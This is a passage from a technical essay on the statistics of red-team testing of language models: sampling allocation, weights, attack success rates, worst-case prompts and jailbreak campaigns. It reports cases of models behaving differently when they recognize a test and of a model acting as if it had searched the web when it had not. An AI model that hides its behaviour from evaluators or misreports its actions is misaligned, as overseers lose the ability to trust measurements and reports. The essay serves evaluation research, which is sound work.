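A tenfold reduction more than halves the number of queries in D and gives a better estimate of its rate. D's allocation falls by less than tenfold because of the square root. Even so, this isn't enough to measure D's rate well, since a standard error of 20 percent would take about 25,000 queries.

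Calculating an upper bound this way requires a stricter condition, that every harmful response is at least k times as likely from the altered model as from the original. A clean run of n queries on the altered model then gives a bound of about 3/(kn) on the original's failure rate. With k at 10, 299 clean queries would give a bound of 1 in 1,000, and 2,995 would give 1 in 10,000. But the condition has to hold even for failures that nobody has seen. Source 2 makes full answers 10,000 times as likely but partial help only one-eighth as likely, so this bound would not apply to it.

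The savings also shrink if failures vary between prompts. Importance sampling reduces the variation among responses to the same prompt, but not the variation from one prompt to another. If ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt, and the team samples one response per prompt, a tenfold reduction for each prompt reduces the variance for the whole category by a factor of

1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/10]

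This is 5.3 when ρ is 0.1 and only 1.8 when ρ is 0.5. If a few prompts cause all the failures, ρ is 1 and importance sampling over responses doesn't help.

The team should therefore keep the plain floor of 2,995 queries in D and add importance sampling to it. Moving another 300 queries from the other strata to an altered model would raise the standard error of the overall rate only from 0.160 to 0.163 points. If these queries gave an estimate above the plain upper bound, the team would have reason to investigate. If the estimate were much lower, the plain bound would still be safer to report, because the altered model may not fail in all the ways the original does.

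## Which population do the weights and rates describe?

The weights and rates describe the requests from which the team drew its prompts, in the proportions set by the target weights. For many red-team results, nobody has specified those requests. People or models write the prompts to make the tested model fail, so the prompts aren't a random sample. A more persistent attack or a stricter grader would also produce a different rate for the same model. A critic could conclude that an overall rate of 1.895 percent doesn't describe any population.

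### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) develop this objection in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that somebody first has to define. The definition needs a success criterion (which responses count as harmful), a goal distribution (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often) and a set of conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the quantities behind them are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately, which it calls measurement validity.

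One study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for an older attack. It generated 392 responses to each request for the new attack and graded the most promising one, but it generated only one response to each request for the older attack. A request that gets a harmful answer 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so the two rates measure different things.

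Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20 percent under almost all the sampling settings that the new attack varied, and only the rate for the best of 49 tries rose. They also sent 160 prompts from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. This succeeded on 83 percent of the prompts, while the best of that study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88 percent under a different grader.

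The same 160 prompts illustrate the problem of validity. Each was supposed to ask for something that AI companies prohibit, but one asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not in two. The choice of grader can also reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In results they cite, an attack's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64 and 36 percent with a ChatGPT grader.

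Stratified sampling answers part of this objection. A sampling frame is the list or source from which a team draws its prompts at random. The frame and the target weights together make the goal distribution explicit, and allowing one response per query fixes the number of tries. Two models tested this way have comparable rates, provided the grader is equally accurate on both. But an explicit frame can still be a poor choice. For example, a frame could consist only of prompts that worked on last year's model, and few people would want to know the harm rate for that population.

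### Where the target weights come from

Hait lists three possible sources of target weights, which are deployment logs, a population defined by policy, and a deliberately chosen mixture. For a red team, the main candidates are usage logs, a threat model (a description of who might attack and what they want), and the priorities in a company's policy. The table applies invented weights of each kind to the example's harm rates.

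| Source of the weights | A | B | C | D | Overall rate | What the rate means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 1.90% | Share of users' risky requests that get a harmful answer |
| Threat model | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95% | Chance that one request from the assumed attackers succeeds |
| Policy priorities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00% | An index in which every category counts equally |

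Weapons requests get 300 times as much weight under the threat model as in the logs, yet the overall rate under the threat model is only half as high because the tested model refuses those requests most reliably. Measuring how dangerous the attackers are would require severity weights, so the lower rate doesn't mean they are less dangerous.

Only an overall rate based on logs gives the company a forecast it can check after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and used the rate of bad responses to predict the rate after release.

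For categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, made up of real prompts that had caused failures before, was right 54 percent of the time. This is good evidence that prompts chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use. But for GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better.

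Logs also omit some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to share their data. Someone planning a serious crime might well fall into one of these categories. Usage also changes over time. Misbehavior rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, and old logs can't contain requests that only a new capability makes possible.

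Outside testers rarely have access to logs. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time.

A threat model can cover attackers who are missing from the logs, but its weights are expert judgments that nobody can check by counting. Policy weights are easier to agree on. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to each combination of 14 policy categories and eight languages. Its coverage score is the share of combinations in which an automated attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. A combination with a success rate of 9 percent adds nothing to the score, while one with 11 percent counts in full. The score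 can rank models or attackers, but it isn't the probability of any event.

### Errors in the weights

Suppose the weight of stratum h is too low by ΔW, and the other weights are too high in proportion. Correcting the mistake changes the overall rate by

ΔW × (p_h − average harm rate of the other strata)

If C's true weight were 0.098 instead of 0.049, the overall rate would be 0.16 percentage points higher. More queries would not reduce this difference, which is as large as the standard error under the floor design.

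An error in D's weight barely changes the overall rate. If the true weight were 0.01, ten times the assumed value, the rate would fall from 1.895 to 1.878 percent. But in 100 million requests from this population, a service would give about 100 harmful answers about weapons instead of ten. With a severity weight of 10,000 for D, total harm would be 44 percent higher. The team should therefore report D's weight with its own margin of error.

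Such a small weight is hard to estimate. A random sample of 100,000 logged requests should contain about 100 weapons requests, which gives a standard error of 10 percent of the weight if people sort the requests correctly. If a classifier sorts them instead, with 90 percent of the weapons requests found and 0.5 percent of the rest wrongly flagged, the estimate of D's weight will be 0.0059, almost six times too high.

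When the right weights are in dispute, a team can report the overall rate under several sets of them. This rate is linear in the weights, so any blend of the candidate sets gives a rate between the lowest and highest reported rates. Hait uses this property to draw conclusions that hold for a whole range of targets by checking only the corners of that range. Under the floor design, the equal weights in the table would give an expected upper bound of about 2.4 percent, just under the 2.5 percent limit from the release example. The expected upper bound would be smaller under the other two sets.

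### From test prompts to real requests

Even with the right weights, the test prompts in each category have to resemble real requests. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

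The comparison covers ordinary use only. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from everyday queries and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attack traffic that would show whether one does, and Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

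A test that finds no failures limits the harm rate only for the population it sampled. A model might fail on only one kind of request. If that kind is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real requests, the test can find no failures even though the model fails nearly all the time in use. To rule this out, the team needs a linking assumption, which states how the tested population is related to the population of real requests.

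One can assume that no kind of request is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most k times the rate in the test. If k is 10, D's upper bound of 0.1 percent after 2,995 clean queries becomes 1 percent for real weapons requests. The calculations in the example assume that k is 1 within every stratum, which is the strongest version of this assumption.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the error can be without such an assumption. One of the paper's illustrations is a self-driving car that engineers test almost entirely on clear roads and sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test queries that trigger the failure, δ the share of real requests that do, and L the difference in harm between triggering and other requests. After m random test queries, the average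 error in the estimated risk can be at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof compares two models that differ only on the triggering requests. If the test contains none of these, the tester can't tell the models apart, and any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 of the team's weapons queries but in 5 percent of real ones, and that one model always fails on it while the other never does. After 2,995 queries, the estimate for at least one model will be off by an average of at least 1.2 percentage points, which is 12 times the bound the team would report. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that any real model behaves this way.

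### Attackers who look for the weakest prompt

A stratum's average failure rate describes people who send typical requests, but an attacker looks for the request most likely to work. Suppose one weapons prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail 10 percent of the time, and the others never do. D's harm rate is still 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who has found the weak prompt and sends it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting an answer. The red team's 2,995 random queries would include only about three such prompts, so the team would probably still see no failures.

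For this attacker, the relevant quantity is the failure rate of the worst prompt, or the chance of at least one success in many tries, which a team can forecast from repeated sampling. Using the worst case instead of the average can greatly change how good a defense looks. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on preventing attackers from removing open models' refusals, scores each defense on safety, usability and general knowledge. When it based the safety part on the most successful attack instead of the average over attacks, its own method lost 7 percent of its score and a competing method, LAT, lost 58 percent.

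*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also finds that heavily trained models look much safer in casual use than they do under attack. It warns operators not to reuse an assessment for a new version of a model, even after a minor upgrade.

Allocation can still help here if the team divides its queries by attack method as well as by harm. Four categories and five attack methods make 20 combinations, with 500 queries each if divided evenly. If none of the queries produce failures, the upper bound on the failure rate of the worst combination is about 1.2 percent after correcting for 20 bounds. If some do, the highest observed rate will usually overstate that combination's true rate, because it partly reflects luck. For example, if every combination has a true rate of 2 percent, the highest observed rate among the 20 will typically exceed 3 percent. The team should therefore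 reserve some queries to retest the combination that appears worst.

Averages over fixed prompts can't represent an attacker who learns from each refusal, so the team may also want to run whole campaigns. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks an unacceptable model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. With fixed prompts, and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 for the unacceptable model and 1 in 2,000 for the acceptable one, the same drop would take about 4,400 queries with no harmful response.

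However, even if a campaign has a high success rate, its failure is weak evidence that a model is acceptable when the campaign breaks acceptable models almost as often as unacceptable ones. If it broke 90 percent of unacceptable models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns would divide the odds that the model is unacceptable by less than eight. To learn how often the campaign breaks unacceptable models, the team has to try it on a model that it knows is unacceptable.

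D's floor of about 3,000 queries would cover 30 campaigns of 100 queries each, which count as only 30 trials. If all 30 failed, the upper bound on the success rate of a similar campaign would be 9.5 percent, which is much higher than 0.1 percent but applies to a more dangerous attacker.

### Category boundaries

Assigning overlapping harms to one category changes the overall rate only when the team uses different rules for its weights and its queries. Suppose 7 percent of all requests are scams that also contain threats, and the model fails on 2 percent of them. If the log analysts count these requests as fraud but the red team tests them as abuse, the weights of A and B become 0.63 and 0.32, and the overall estimate is 0.07 percentage points too low.

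Broad categories such as B, which combines fraud and cyber misuse, cause larger errors. B's harm rate of 1 percent could come from fraud with a weight of 0.24 and a rate of 0.5 percent, and cyber misuse with a weight of 0.01 and a rate of 13 percent. If the team tested equal numbers of fraud and cyber misuse prompts, it would measure a harm rate of 6.75 percent in B and 3.3 percent overall, instead of 1 percent and 1.9 percent. It can avoid this by drawing B's prompts at random from real requests or by making fraud and cyber misuse separate strata.

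Splitting a category also weakens its bounds. If D contains three kinds of weapon and the team divides the 2,995 queries evenly among them, a clean run gives each kind an upper bound of 0.3 percent. The bound of 0.1 percent holds only for an equal mixture of the three.

Hu and colleagues argue for defining harms by policy instead of by a fixed list of examples, because a list can't cover every risk and a model can learn to refuse the listed requests without becoming safer in general. In their alternative, an automated attacker can write any prompt that might lead to a violation. The attacker has to balance how many categories its prompts cover, how varied they are and how closely they resemble real requests, because improving one often worsens another. They recommend prioritizing coverage when looking for risks and realism when estimating violation rates.

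A harm that is missing from the taxonomy has a weight of zero and gets no queries. OpenAI encountered such a harm when GPT-5.1 began using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release, though they call the evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior. Even after the behavior was known, its rate was hard to predict, and their forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times lower than the actual rate.

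A red team can reserve some queries for requests drawn from all traffic and have people read the responses without a list of harms in mind. With 300 such queries, the team has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a problem that affects 1 percent of responses. Rarer problems need proportionally more queries.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so even prompts that match real requests in subject and difficulty can give the wrong harm rate. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. The experiment measured whether models can recognize a test when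 asked, not how often they think about it unprompted.

The contrast was sharper in OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, and it labelled 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from every kind of conventional test. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 63.3 percent when the model's reasoning mentioned being tested and 36.3 percent when it didn't. Part of that gap could arise because blatantly harmful prompts make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. The forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that concludes this awareness inflates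 measured safety. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which saying that a test was under way had little effect on what reasoning models did.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside group declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues note that awareness of being tested can bias results in either direction, since a model might also misbehave in a simulation because it believes nothing there has real consequences.

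In D, a modest change in behavior would invalidate the upper bound. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 1,000 weapons requests that it takes to be real, but on only 1 in 10,000 that it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99 percent of the red team's queries as tests, there is a 72 percent chance that 2,995 queries will produce no failures, instead of the 5 percent used to calculate the bound. More queries of the same kind would only measure the lower rate more precisely.

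Using real conversations reduces the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. But they acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million, and they suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. OpenAI's summary recommends conventional tests for rare and severe risks and simulation for problems common in traffic.

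A red team could therefore take its prompts for A, B and C from logs. For D, it would have to search millions of logged requests to find enough real ones about weapons, so it will probably write most of its prompts itself. It should then check how often the model identifies those prompts as tests before it relies on a run with no failures.
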